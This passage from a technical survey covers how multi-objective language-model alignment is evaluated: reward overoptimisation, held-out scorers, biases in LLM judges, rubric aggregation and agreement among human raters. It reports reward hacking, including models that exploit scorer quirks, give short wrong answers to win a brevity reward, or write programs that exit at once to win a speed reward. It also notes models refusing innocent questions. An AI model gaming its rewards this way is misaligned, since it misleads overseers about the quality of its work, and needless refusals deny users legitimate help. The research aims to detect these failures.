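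*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that DPO, which has no separate reward model, also degrades as the model drifts further from its starting point. Retraining the reward model between rounds of optimization helped in the simulations of *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), but the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives two examples of what models learn: verbose, confident replies that are no more helpful, and repeated rare tokens that happen to raise the score. An invented example shows how a rare flaw of the second kind comes to dominate. Suppose the quality of ordinary replies is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scorer adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. One reply in 100 has a quirk that earns it a score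 of 10, although the reply's quality is −3. A developer samples n replies and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Replies sampled | Average score of the chosen reply | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| 16 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| 64 | 6.5 | −0.6 |

Without the quirk, quality would have kept rising at half the rate of the score, so an imperfect scorer doesn't always make quality fall. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* argues, the outcome depends on whether the scorer's errors favour the kinds of reply that optimization finds.

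With several objectives, the compromise settings can be the most vulnerable. If we leave out the quirk, the share of the gain in weighted score that reflects real quality is

Var(w·q) / [Var(w·q) + Var(w·e)]

where q and e are now lists with one entry per objective. With all the weight on one objective, the share is 50%. Now suppose the true qualities of two objectives have a correlation of −0.6 and the two scorers make independent errors. At equal weights, the variance of the weighted quality is (1 − 0.6)/2 = 0.2 and the variance of the weighted error is 0.5, so only 29% of the gain is real. Conflict leaves little real quality to select for, while the errors remain. The result is less severe if the errors also oppose each other, for example because one scorer overvalues length and the other brevity.

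Moskovitz and colleagues, who worked with several rule-based rewards, proposed stopping before the decline begins. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies their idea to a single reward model. The method first trains without a drift penalty to find the "proxy point", the reward value beyond which further gains are no longer worth having. A second run must then reach that value while staying as close as possible to the starting model. Finding the point requires a better measure of quality than the reward. A steerable model might also need a different point for each setting of the reward weights.

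### When accurate scores add up to a bad result

Combining several rewards can also fail when each reward is accurate. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) show this on maths and programming tasks in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. In one example, they trained Qwen3-1.7B with one point for a correct answer and one for a reply under 200 tokens. When asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, this model replied with only "1" in eight tokens, while a version trained only on correctness reached the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens. In other runs, models wrote programs that exited immediately to earn a reward for speed.

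Their analysis shows why the sum can favour the shortcut. Suppose a careful strategy gives a correct answer 91% of the time and a short reply 10% of the time, for an average of 1.01 points. A shortcut always gives a short reply and is correct 10% of the time, for an average of 1.10. Training on the sum moves the model towards the shortcut, even if it starts out mostly using the careful strategy. In the maths failure that Yuan and colleagues describe, a correct and concise reply had the highest total, but training failed to find it. A better search would not help here, because the shortcut has the higher expected total.

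Li and colleagues instead reward brevity only when the answer is correct. For Qwen3-4B, this raised the chance of at least one correct answer in four attempts from 0.220 to 0.581. Replies were still 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. *COPO* (2025) describes the same drift towards the easier objective when one reward covers format and another covers correctness.

These failures are easy to detect in maths because problems have correct answers to check against, which open-ended text lacks. A model trained on the sum of humour and helpfulness scores could raise the total by shifting towards whichever score is easier to increase. Reporting each score separately would reveal the shift, but only a different scorer or a person could show whether the text had improved on the objective whose score rose.

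### Re-scoring MAESTRO's replies

Lee and colleagues also scored the replies that each method had already produced for harmlessness and helpfulness with reward models that were not used in training. MAESTRO still had the outermost front on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF. The front for Rewards-in-Context, which puts target scores in the prompt, fell well inside those of the methods trained by reinforcement learning.

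Lee and colleagues say that Rewards-in-Context trains well under the original scorers, but their own results on BeaverTails give a less favourable picture.

| Method | Hypervolume, training scorers | Inner product score, training scorers |
|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 1.320 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 1.124 |
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 0.976 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.766 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.828 |

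Rewards-in-Context already had the lowest hypervolume, and the held-out scorers widened the gap. Lee and colleagues plot the held-out fronts but do not report their hypervolumes, so readers cannot calculate how much of each method's advantage remained.

Their explanation is that Rewards-in-Context learns to reproduce replies with particular scores, which ties it closely to the models that gave those scores. This is plausible but incomplete, because the other methods maximize the same scores directly and should be prone to overoptimization too. The drift penalty in their training may have protected them. Asking Rewards-in-Context for lower scores would be a useful test. If the held-out scores improved, the original targets were probably too high, given that the reward models are imperfect.

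Every method refused some innocent questions on HH-RLHF, such as the one about yogurt. Lee and colleagues note that the same refusal gets a positive score from one scorer and a negative score from the other. The change of sign means little by itself, because each scorer's zero is arbitrary, but the shape of the fronts is better evidence. Under the held-out scorers, the half of each front that favours harmlessness gets worse on both objectives, so a user who asked for more harmlessness would get less helpful replies that were no safer.

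Lee and colleagues therefore treat BeaverTails as the clean comparison, although it too contains questions, like the one about hunting, that a model shouldn't simply refuse. They also re-scored only harmlessness and helpfulness, not humour, the objective whose scorer seems to match its name least.

### Errors that two scorers share

A scorer can be held out and still make the same mistakes as the training scorer. Suppose quality, the training scorer's error and the held-out scorer's error all have the same variance, and the two errors have correlation c. If selecting replies by the training score raises that score by G, then

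rise in real quality = G/2

rise in held-out score = (1 + c) · G/2

If the errors are independent, the held-out scorer measures the real gain exactly. With c = 0.5 it overstates the gain by half, and with c = 1 it adds no information. Two reward models could easily have a high c if they were trained on the same human comparisons or built on the same language model. For example, if the annotators tended to choose longer replies, both models will have learned to favour length.

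Combining several reward models reduces only the errors they do not share. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends such ensembles to bring training closer to its true aim. Li and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that the models in an ensemble share systematic errors, so combining them reduces overoptimization without eliminating it.

The held-out scorer may also be inaccurate, so it isn't automatically right when the two scorers disagree about a reply. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether 24 reward models could rank replies correctly for users with different preferences. The best model picked the right reply from a set of candidates only 49.27% of the time. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), which tests six dimensions of preference separately, likewise found that reward models often have difficulty capturing several at once.

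Using a different judge model does not change how the objective is defined. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* originally used one model both to label training data and to judge how engaging the trained model's maths explanations were. A second check on 500 problems with GPT-4o confirmed the gains. But GPT-4o received the same instructions as the first judge, so a poor definition of "engaging" would have affected both.

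### Testing with held-out scorers

A better test doesn't require retraining the methods, because an evaluator can rescore saved replies. The procedure below keeps the scorer used in training, because comparing its scores with those from other scorers shows how much of a gain depends on that scorer.

1. Before training, set aside at least two scorers for each objective. Choose ones with different training data and different underlying language models, and publish both facts.

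2. Check each scorer against human choices on that objective. Include replies from heavily optimized models, because accuracy on ordinary comparisons can mislead. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that reward models that reason before scoring do better on validation tests, but that this advantage often reverses when they guide training. For harmlessness, include harmless questions, and reject any scorer that consistently ranks refusals above good answers.

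3. Generate replies once for every method and every setting of the weights. Score the same texts with all the scorers.

4. For each prompt, subtract the starting model's average score. Then divide by the typical spread of its scores for replies to the same prompt. This removes the arbitrary zero and puts the gains in comparable units.

5. Report the gain on each objective under each scorer. Suppose method P gains 2.0 units under the training scorer and 1.2 under a held-out one, while method Q gains 2.4 and 0.6. Q leads on the training score, but P keeps 60% of its gain and Q only 25%. Some shrinkage is normal even without a quirk, so the comparison between methods is more informative than either percentage alone.

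6. Repeat the scoring at several points during training. If the held-out score peaks while the training score continues to rise, later versions of the model are probably overoptimized. An evaluator who uses the held-out scorer to pick the best version needs another scorer for the final result, because the first has now influenced the model.

7. Ask people to judge the replies on which the scorers disagree most, along with a random sample. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) uses large disagreements to compare reward models, and its rankings differ significantly from those of earlier benchmarks. The random sample is necessary because errors that all the scorers share produce no disagreement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also recommends adversarial prompts and safety tests, which could reveal quirks that ordinary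 prompts rarely trigger.

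## Scoring with language-model judges and rubrics

A held-out scorer can also be a general language model prompted with scoring instructions. The evaluator can then switch from scoring humour to scoring faithfulness by rewriting a few sentences of the prompt instead of training a new reward model. This helps only if the judge scores the objective stated in the prompt, and other qualities of the text often influence its scores.

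### One judgement from start to finish

Suppose a tenant asks a model for a letter that gives the landlord 14 days to repair a broken boiler. To score the letter for politeness, the evaluator sends a language-model judge the tenant's request, the letter, a definition of politeness and a scale, such as 0 to 10. The judge writes a short analysis and then a number, which a program extracts. The evaluator repeats this for every objective and either reports the scores separately or combines them.

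Language-model judges tend to agree more closely with human ratings when they write an analysis before giving a score. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5's scores for news summaries with human ratings. The average correlation was 0.40 when the model gave only a score, 0.45 when it explained the score afterwards and 0.52 when it wrote its analysis first. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (Li and Chaturvedi, 2026) found a similar but less reliable benefit with newer models. Writing the analysis first helped five of the seven models tested both ways. It raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.305 to 0.415 for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 0.382 to 0.407 for Qwen3-32B.

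The evaluator also has to decide whether to ask the judge about one criterion at a time or all of them together. When people rate several qualities together, they tend to let one impression affect the rest (the halo effect). *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) therefore uses a separate request for each criterion in its main runs. In Li and Chaturvedi's tests, however, separate requests kept the criteria clearly more distinct only for Qwen3-32B. They made little difference for Llama 3.3 70B, and Gemma 3 27B did slightly better with all the criteria in one request.

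### Ratings, comparisons and rubrics

Rating each reply alone takes little compute, but a 7 for one request may not mean the same as a 7 for another, and two good replies often receive the same score. Choosing the better of two replies requires a finer distinction but doesn't show whether both are bad. With a rubric, the judge can use either method on each criterion. The compute required varies widely, as these figures for eight replies to one request and a rubric of five criteria show.

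| Procedure | Requests to the judge |
|---|---|
| One overall rating per reply | 8 |
| One rating per reply and criterion | 40 |
| One overall choice per pair | 28 |
| One request per pair, with a choice on every criterion | 28 |
| One request per pair and criterion | 140 |

In *MatrixReward*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested three of these procedures as sources of training rewards for Qwen3-8B. The model averaged 63.0 on four benchmarks when the judge compared pairs of replies on each criterion separately. Comparing pairs on all the criteria in one request took fewer requests and lowered the average only slightly, to 62.2. When the judge rated each reply alone, the average was 57.9.

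The advantage of comparisons over ratings is less certain, because the judge that supplied the rewards also scored the tests. The gap was 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.3 on Arena-Hard, which both compare replies in pairs, but less than two points on WildBench and on WritingBench, which scores each reply alone. Much of the gain may come from using pairwise comparisons in both training and testing.

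Breaking a criterion into yes-or-no questions has also had mixed results. Li and Chaturvedi tried this with three models on summaries and conversations, and agreement with human ratings fell in five of the six cases. On summaries, the resulting scores depended less on other criteria than ordinary ratings did, but on conversations they depended more.

### Order, style and family resemblance

A judge comparing two replies may favour one because of the order in which they appear. "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" (2023) tested GPT-4 on pairs of similar answers in both orders, and it gave the same verdict on only 65% of them. Shuffling the order prevents this bias from consistently helping one method, but adds noise. It is better to judge each pair in both orders and average the results. For example, if appearing first adds 0.5 to a reply's log-odds of winning, the first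 of two equally good replies wins 62% of the time, and averaging restores 50%. This doubles the number of judgements, and a verdict that flips doesn't show which reply is better. The share of flipped verdicts is easy to report, and readers need it for the judge actually used, since the 2023 figure may not apply to current models.

Language-model judges can penalise poor style more than wrong content. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, spelling mistakes lowered GPT-3.5's overall score for a text by 1.70 points on a five-point scale, while reversing the meaning of a statement lowered it by only 0.31. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) describes a scoring system for written answers to test questions that was much less sensitive to style. Spelling errors noticeably affected its scores only when they reached more than 30% of characters, and simpler vocabulary and sentences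 made little difference. Giving the judge a narrower task can also reduce the influence of style. FactScore, for example, splits a summary into individual claims and checks whether the source supports each one. This works for faithfulness, but not for qualities such as humour and warmth, which can't be broken down into claims.

A judge may also favour text that resembles its own. AlpacaEval 2 is exposed to this bias because GPT-4 Turbo compares other models' answers with its own. The bias could give an advantage to a model trained to imitate GPT-4, though it would not change the ranking if it affected every model equally.

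In the CONCUR experiments, Leng and colleagues had a Gemma model and a Qwen model score the same writing, which allows a rough check of whether judges favor models from their own family. Before training, OLMo-3-7B led Qwen3-8B by 8.4 points with the Gemma judge and by 4.7 with the Qwen judge, as expected if the Qwen judge favored its own family. After GDPO training, however, Qwen3-8B led OLMo by 7.6 points with the Gemma judge and 7.7 with the Qwen judge, so the earlier difference may have another cause, such as how each judge treats poor writing. It is still sensible to choose a judge from a family unrelated to the compared models, but this offers incomplete protection because many models learn from other companies' models.

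### The length correction in AlpacaEval 2

"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" demonstrates the effect of length by changing only the instructions to GPT-4 Turbo. The model's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for detail. With the paper's length correction, the figures were 41.9% and 51.6%.

The correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

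P(judge prefers the model) = σ(θ + φ · tanh(ΔL/s) + ψ · γ_x)

Here θ is the model's general advantage over the reference, ΔL is the difference in length between their answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The last term, ψ · γ_x, accounts for the difficulty γ_x of instruction x, which may affect the two models differently. To obtain the corrected win rate, AlpacaEval 2 drops the length term and averages σ(θ + ψ · γ_x) over all instructions.

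Suppose θ is 0.2, φ is 0.8 and difficulty has no effect. On an instruction where the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference, the expected win rate is 69%, compared with 55% without the length term.

The length correction assumes that the whole association between length and winning is bias. If a model writes longer answers when it has more useful information to give, those answers may win because of that information, and the correction removes some of this real advantage. The regression also works only if the length difference varies. If a model's answers were always 100 words longer than the reference, the regression could not separate the effect of length from the model's general advantage.

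When a user asks a steerable model to be thorough, the correction would partly discount what the user requested. It also does not adjust for other habits, such as heavy use of headings and lists.

Newer judges may need less correction, at least for crude padding. In the scoring system in *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?*, restating the question did not raise an answer's score, and duplicating parts of the answer generally lowered it. But an optimized model is more likely to add plausible, unnecessary detail than to repeat itself, and the study's conclusions about padding do not cover such detail.

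### When every score rises together

A judge without any of these biases could still fail to distinguish between the objectives. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained *MetaAligner*, a model that rewrites other models' replies to improve the objectives named in its prompt. They applied it to replies from LLaMA2-Chat-70B, and GPT-4 scored the results from 0 to 10. When the prompt named only instruction-following, GPT-4's scores for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness rose as well.

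The improvement may be real, since a reply that does what the user asked is usually more helpful. GPT-4 may also have given higher marks for honesty because the reply looked better in general. The preference labels in the training data came from GPT-4 too, so if it had mixed the objectives when labelling, the rewriting model would have learned to do the same.

A simple model shows why the scores alone cannot settle the question. Let g₁ and g₂ be the real gains on two objectives, and let c be the share of each gain that spills over into the other score:

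measured gain on objective 1 = g₁ + c · g₂

measured gain on objective 2 = g₂ + c · g₁

Suppose the measured gains are 1.0 and 0.4. If c is 0.4, the second objective hasn't improved at all. If c is 0.1, about 0.30 of its measured 0.4 gain is real.

Spill-over can make a trade-off look like an improvement on both objectives. With c at 0.4, a real gain of 1 on the first objective and a real loss of 0.3 on the second produce measured gains of 0.88 and 0.10. Spill-over might also explain why the DeepSeek judge in Tan and colleagues' experiment rated a model trained only for helpfulness almost as harmless as one trained only for harmlessness.

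### Damaging one quality at a time

An evaluator can estimate c by damaging one quality of a text and seeing which scores fall. Hu and colleagues did this with 1,000 summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables. GPT-4 produced 18 damaged versions of each text, for example by misspelling words, deleting a sentence or contradicting the source. Forty annotators checked a sample to establish which qualities each kind of damage should affect. When given detailed definitions, they agreed with the researchers' expectations 94.4% of the time.

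The table gives the average fall in GPT-3.5's scores for five kinds of damage.

| Damage | Fluency | Coherence | Informativeness | Agreement with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 1.16 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| Conflicting facts | 2.80 | 2.91 | 2.52 | 3.68 |
| Reversed statement | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| Deleted sentence | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Sentences reordered | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

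Spelling mistakes lowered informativeness scores by about a fifth as much as fluency scores. Conflicting facts lowered fluency scores by 76% as much as scores for agreement with the source. In one example, the altered summary claimed that Apple was the best tablet brand when the original had recommended others, but its sentences were still well formed. A judge's value of c therefore depends on the type of flaw, so the test has to cover the flaws that the compared models are likely to have.

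The last two rows show the opposite problem. Deleting a sentence barely changed the informativeness score, and shuffling the sentences barely changed the coherence score. A judge that fails to detect the errors introduced into a text can appear to distinguish between the criteria because none of its scores change.

GPT-4 noticed more of the intended damage than GPT-3.5 did, but it also changed unrelated scores more. GPT-4 also scored MetaAligner's replies, so this spill-over probably contributed to the rise in scores on all four objectives. How much is unclear, because Hu and colleagues tested different objectives and often introduced severe damage. Telling the judges to consider only the stated criterion helped slightly and inconsistently.

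### Judges from 2025 and 2026

Li and Chaturvedi tested newer judges on texts that people had already rated on several criteria, so they did not need to damage any texts. Their measure, CorrGap, is based on the idea that if a judge confuses relevance with general quality, it will rate relevance reasonably well on summaries that are equally good or bad at everything, but less well on a relevant summary that is badly written.

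For each criterion, they compare a text's percentile in the human ratings with its average percentile on the other criteria. Among texts with the same human score, the half with smaller differences goes into an even group and the rest into an uneven group. Then

CorrGap = | correlation in the even group − correlation in the uneven group |

where each correlation is between the judge's scores and the human scores. FactScore, which should be hard to distract, had gaps of 0.05 to 0.06 for faithfulness, none of them statistically significant. A general judge prompted to score the same quality had gaps of 0.12 to 0.22.

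GPT-5.4 Mini had the best overall result of the ten models tested. The table shows its average across the criteria for each kind of text.

| Texts | Correlation with people | CorrGap | Criteria with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.476 | 0.203 | 4 of 4 |
| Conversations | 0.506 | 0.090 | 1 of 4 |
| Stories | 0.334 | 0.114 | 5 of 6 |
| Review summaries | 0.418 | 0.195 | 3 of 4 |

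The problem was therefore still common in 2026, and a larger model did not reliably reduce it. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with people much more often than Llama 3.1 8B did, but its average gap was slightly larger (0.183 compared with 0.166).

Small gaps need caution because CorrGap ignores the direction of the difference, so chance alone pushes it above zero, especially for the review summaries, of which there are only 140. The human ratings may also contain a halo effect. Li and Chaturvedi found that annotators agreed about equally often in both groups, but annotators who share the same bias would also agree with each other.

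Their remedy, DimCheck, edits the judge's written analysis before the final score. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B was rating relevance but wrote that the summary was "somewhat disjointed and lacks a clear narrative flow". DimCheck removes such comments, one unrelated criterion at a time, and has the judge score again. This reduced the average gap by 10% to 15% for three models and left agreement with people almost unchanged. Most of the confusion remained, and all four criteria for news summaries still had significant gaps. Explicitly telling the judge to ignore the other criteria had almost no effect, much as Hu and colleagues had found two years earlier.

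The low correlations for stories are also a reason for caution when using language-model judges on creative writing. If we ignore ties, a rank correlation of 0.334 means the judge and the human raters order about two thirds of pairs the same way, compared with half for random scores. None of the ten models exceeded 0.35 with any of the three standard prompting methods.

### How an average can hide a failure

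After scoring each criterion, an evaluator usually adds or averages the scores. Suppose the judge gives these scores to two versions of the tenant's letter.

| Criterion | Letter P | Letter Q |
|---|---|---|
| States the 14-day deadline | 0 | 10 |
| Politeness | 10 | 7 |
| Clarity | 10 | 7 |
| Organisation | 10 | 7 |
| Grammar | 10 | 8 |
| Average | 8.0 | 7.8 |

Letter P wins although it leaves out the main thing the tenant asked for. Giving the deadline slightly more weight would reverse the result, but adding another criterion for style could reverse it again. The number of points available for each criterion can also act as a hidden weight. Zhao and colleagues, for example, train Writer-R1 on the sum of all criterion scores divided by the highest possible sum. Their rubrics have five to eight performance levels per criterion, with two points per level, so a criterion with eight levels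 counts about 1.6 times as much as one with five.

A veto would reject letter P, and a rule that uses the lowest score would give P zero and Q seven. Both rules increase the effect of the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of satisfied requirements, and its errors are independent, a veto on four essential requirements rejects about 19% of perfect replies.

Huang and colleagues found that using a veto as the training reward produced worse models than equal weights did. An evaluator can still use a veto in a test, and report the share of replies that fail an essential requirement alongside the average.

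Shen and colleagues propose a different way to stop strengths from cancelling weaknesses. MatrixReward records how often each reply beats the others on each criterion. It then calculates how close the reply is to an ideal one with the best win rate on every criterion, and how far it is from one with the worst. The reward is

D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻)

where D⁺ is the distance to the ideal reply and D⁻ is the distance to the worst one. With the same judge in training and testing, this gave an average benchmark score of 63.0, compared with 59.8 for a weighted average.

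However, the formula does not always prevent cancellation. Suppose three replies have win rates of (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) on two equally weighted criteria. Each reply is equally far from the ideal and the worst, so all three score 0.5, the same as their average win rate. Evaluators still need to check each criterion separately to see whether a reply failed on it.

### Agreement between judges

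Different judges may disagree about some criteria much more than others, and a simple percentage can conceal this. Suppose 5% of replies are unsafe and two judges each flag 5% at random. They agree on 90.5% of replies, almost always because neither flags anything, although neither can recognize an unsafe reply. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

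In this example κ is zero. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends such corrected measures because raw agreement can greatly overstate consistency when one verdict dominates. The 98.4% agreement on safety that Janiak and colleagues reported between their judge and human annotators is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often each verdict occurred. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree* also concludes that judges are better suited to detecting clear, superficial signs of danger than to judging behaviour that depends on context.

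Judges also differ in how strictly they mark. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) treats them like human essay markers, comparing their severity, halo and reliability with those of trained human raters. It also checks for changes between versions of the same judge. If a new version is more lenient, a model tested later will seem to have improved even when its text is no better.

### A second judge for CONCUR

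CONCUR uses two judges, a Gemma model that also supplied training rewards and a Qwen model that did not. The Qwen judge was much stricter, scoring GDPO's replies about 12 points lower for every starting model, so only comparisons between scores from the same judge are useful.

The table compares CONCUR-T, the default version of CONCUR, with GDPO on the average of three writing benchmarks. The ranks and pairs cover nine methods, including both versions of CONCUR.

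| Starting model | Lead, training judge | Lead, second judge | Rank, training judge | Rank, second judge | Pairs of methods in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 6.28 | 2.20 | 1 | 1 | 30 of 36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.42 | 5.59 | 1 | 1 | 28 of 36 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 2.90 | 0.92 | 2 | 6 | 23 of 36 |

CONCUR-T kept first place on both Qwen models but fell behind five other methods on OLMo. All nine methods trained with the Gemma judge's rewards, so access to that judge cannot by itself explain the drop. CONCUR-T may have exploited the judge's preferences more effectively than the other methods did. But only three points separated the best and worst methods on OLMo to begin with, so small differences between judges could easily change the order.

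CONCUR-T stayed in first place on Qwen3-4B with the second judge, but the separate benchmarks make that result look less secure. On WritingBench, its lead over GDPO fell from 8.25 points to 1.31, and on Creative Writing v3 a lead of 1.87 became a deficit of 0.40. Most of the remaining advantage came from LongBench-Write, where the lead fell only from 8.73 to 5.66, but half of that benchmark's score comes from a length formula that doesn't depend on the judge. The gain on Qwen3-8B is more convincing, since CONCUR-T's WritingBench lead was still 5.41 points with the second judge, about half the original 11.10.

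## Human judgement of text quality

Researchers check reward models and language-model judges against people's ratings, but people disagree with each other about open-ended text. Suppose six people read the tenant's letter from the previous section and rate its politeness. One skims it and gives a 7 out of habit. Another can't tell from the instructions whether 1 or 10 is the best score. A third thinks any deadline is rude, while a fourth thinks politeness is only a matter of wording. The last two agree that the letter is polite and rather long, but one would send it and the other would prefer something shorter and blunter.

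Evaluators should remove errors caused by carelessness and unclear instructions. Readers also interpret criteria differently and have different tastes, and these real differences would remain even in a perfectly run study.

### Agreement beyond chance

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It can mislead when the raters are people, just as it did for the two judges who flagged replies at random. Suppose two people each mark 100 replies as acceptable or unacceptable.

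| | Rater 2: acceptable | Rater 2: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: acceptable | 78 | 10 |
| Rater 1: unacceptable | 10 | 2 |

Two annotators agree on 80% of the replies. But each calls 88% of them acceptable, so they would agree on 78.9% (0.88² + 0.12²) if they answered at random at that rate. Cohen's κ is therefore (0.800 − 0.789)/(1 − 0.789), or 0.05. If each had called half the replies acceptable and they had still agreed on 80%, κ would be 0.60.

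κ can be low even when raters agree on most items. In the human check reported in *ragR* (2026), two annotators disagreed about the relevance of only one answer in 30, but weighted κ was 0.79. On two other collections, both annotators gave every answer the top rating, so κ is undefined. The paper also reports AC1 and AC2, coefficients that assume less chance agreement when one rating dominates. For the table above, AC1 is 0.75.

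Which coefficient is more useful depends on the purpose of the study. The raters agreed on only two of the 22 replies that at least one of them called unacceptable. That is poor agreement if the aim is to find bad replies, but it matters much less if the aim is to estimate how many are good. Publishing the four counts lets readers decide which coefficient suits their purpose.

Studies with more than two raters often use Krippendorff's α, which is also 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

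### Crowd workers and teachers

*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) is the best-known study of careless rating. The study paired each of 200 story prompts from Reddit with one story by a person and one by GPT-2, both cut to at most 150 words. Three crowd workers and three English teachers rated each story from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. The table gives average scores, with a range where the researchers repeated the task on three days with new workers.

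| Raters | Coherence, human | Coherence, GPT-2 | Relevance, human | Relevance, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, one story at a time | 3.92–4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46–3.71 | 3.44 |
| Crowd workers, both stories together | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers, one story at a time | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

"The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation" compares how crowd workers and English teachers rated stories written by GPT-2 and by people. GPT-2 often wandered off the prompt within a few sentences, but crowd workers who saw one story at a time barely noticed. They noticed more when they saw a GPT-2 story beside a human-written one, which gave them a standard of comparison. The teachers noticed without that help, although they said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a scale, and most crowd workers rated only one or two.

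Many workers had not read the stories properly. About 42% of the ratings came from workers whose median time per story was under 40 seconds, while the teachers averaged 70 seconds on the human stories. The platform recorded longer times because workers opened several tasks at once. One worker with a recorded average of 360 seconds had actually spent 22. On the day with the lowest coherence score, removing the fast workers' ratings raised the score from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38.

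Average relevance ratings also fell from 3.71 to 3.46 across the three days, even though the stories and the rules for selecting workers stayed the same. A researcher who tested two methods on different days could mistake that difference for an improvement, so every rater should see replies from all the methods.

The teachers' results show why a coefficient should be reported with the distribution of scores. All three gave the same grammar score to 24.5% of the GPT-2 stories and the same relevance score to 25.5%. But α was 0.00 for grammar, where nearly every score was high, and 0.54 for relevance, where the scores covered the whole scale.

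Two of the teachers later met to discuss 60 of their largest disagreements. In about 20% of cases, one of them no longer agreed with their own earlier score. Other disagreements arose because the instructions did not specify whether slang that suited the story counted as bad grammar. The two teachers reached a consensus on 80% of the stories, though some of that may have been politeness. Karpinska and colleagues left likability out of the discussion because it is subjective. The teachers' α for likability was slightly below zero.

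### One word with several meanings

Careful raters can still give opposite answers because they understand a criterion differently. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) paired ten prize-winning short stories with stories GPT-4o wrote from the same premises. Readers who didn't know the stories' origins chose the kitschier one in each pair and explained what they meant by kitsch. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4o's story.

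| Meaning of kitsch | Pilot, 60 readers | Main study, 101 readers |
|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 68.2% | 85.1% |
| Easy to read | 70.0% | 70.6% |
| Bad art | 31.0% | 31.8% |
| Niche taste | 38.9% | 42.2% |
| All readers | 50.7% | 59.5% |

The pilot's overall figure averages groups with clear and opposite views, so it looks close to chance. It also includes five readers whose definition was unclear. Readers generally enjoyed GPT-4o's stories more, so a question about enjoyment would have given yet another result.

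A definition in the instructions would have increased agreement, but the result would then apply only to that definition. Including one is usually the right choice when evaluating a multi-objective method, provided it is the definition used in training. For example, MAESTRO's prompt describes humour as brief and casual, which few readers would guess from the word alone.

Narrower questions improve agreement less than one might expect. For *Art or Artifice?* (2023), eight writers and writing teachers proposed measures of creativity, which the researchers condensed into 14 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ending feels natural and earned. Ten experts applied them to 48 stories, 12 from *The New Yorker* and 36 by models of the time, with three experts judging each story. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which collects agreement figures from many studies, lists coefficients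 for these experts including 0.27 for the balance of scene and exposition and 0.37 for literary devices. It also gives 0.19 for three comedians judging the originality of jokes, but over 0.7 for experts identifying unreliable narrators. Agreement seems to depend on whether the answer is in the text. How original a joke seems depends instead on which jokes the reader already knows.

### Trained and general readers

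*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) is the largest recent comparison of expert and lay readers. Writers from leading American graduate programmes and three 2024 AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. The models had only instructions and examples in one condition, while in the other the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the imitated author's complete works. The 28 trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers then made 10,920 blind choices between a human passage and an AI one. The writers never judged their own passages.

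The paper reports odds ratios, which are easy to misread, so the table below converts them all to probabilities. An odds ratio of 8.16 here means that the odds of choosing the AI passage were 8.16 times the odds of choosing the human one. In a two-way choice, the probability of choosing the AI passage is then √8.16/(1 + √8.16), or 74%.

| AI passages | Question | Trained writers chose AI | General readers chose AI |
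|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted | Better written | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned | Closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned | Better written | 58% | 70% |

The two groups disagreed about whether the prompted AI passages were higher in quality than the passages they were compared with. A study that used only one group would have reached a confident conclusion that the other group would reject. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages, but their judgements of quality still differed by 12 points.

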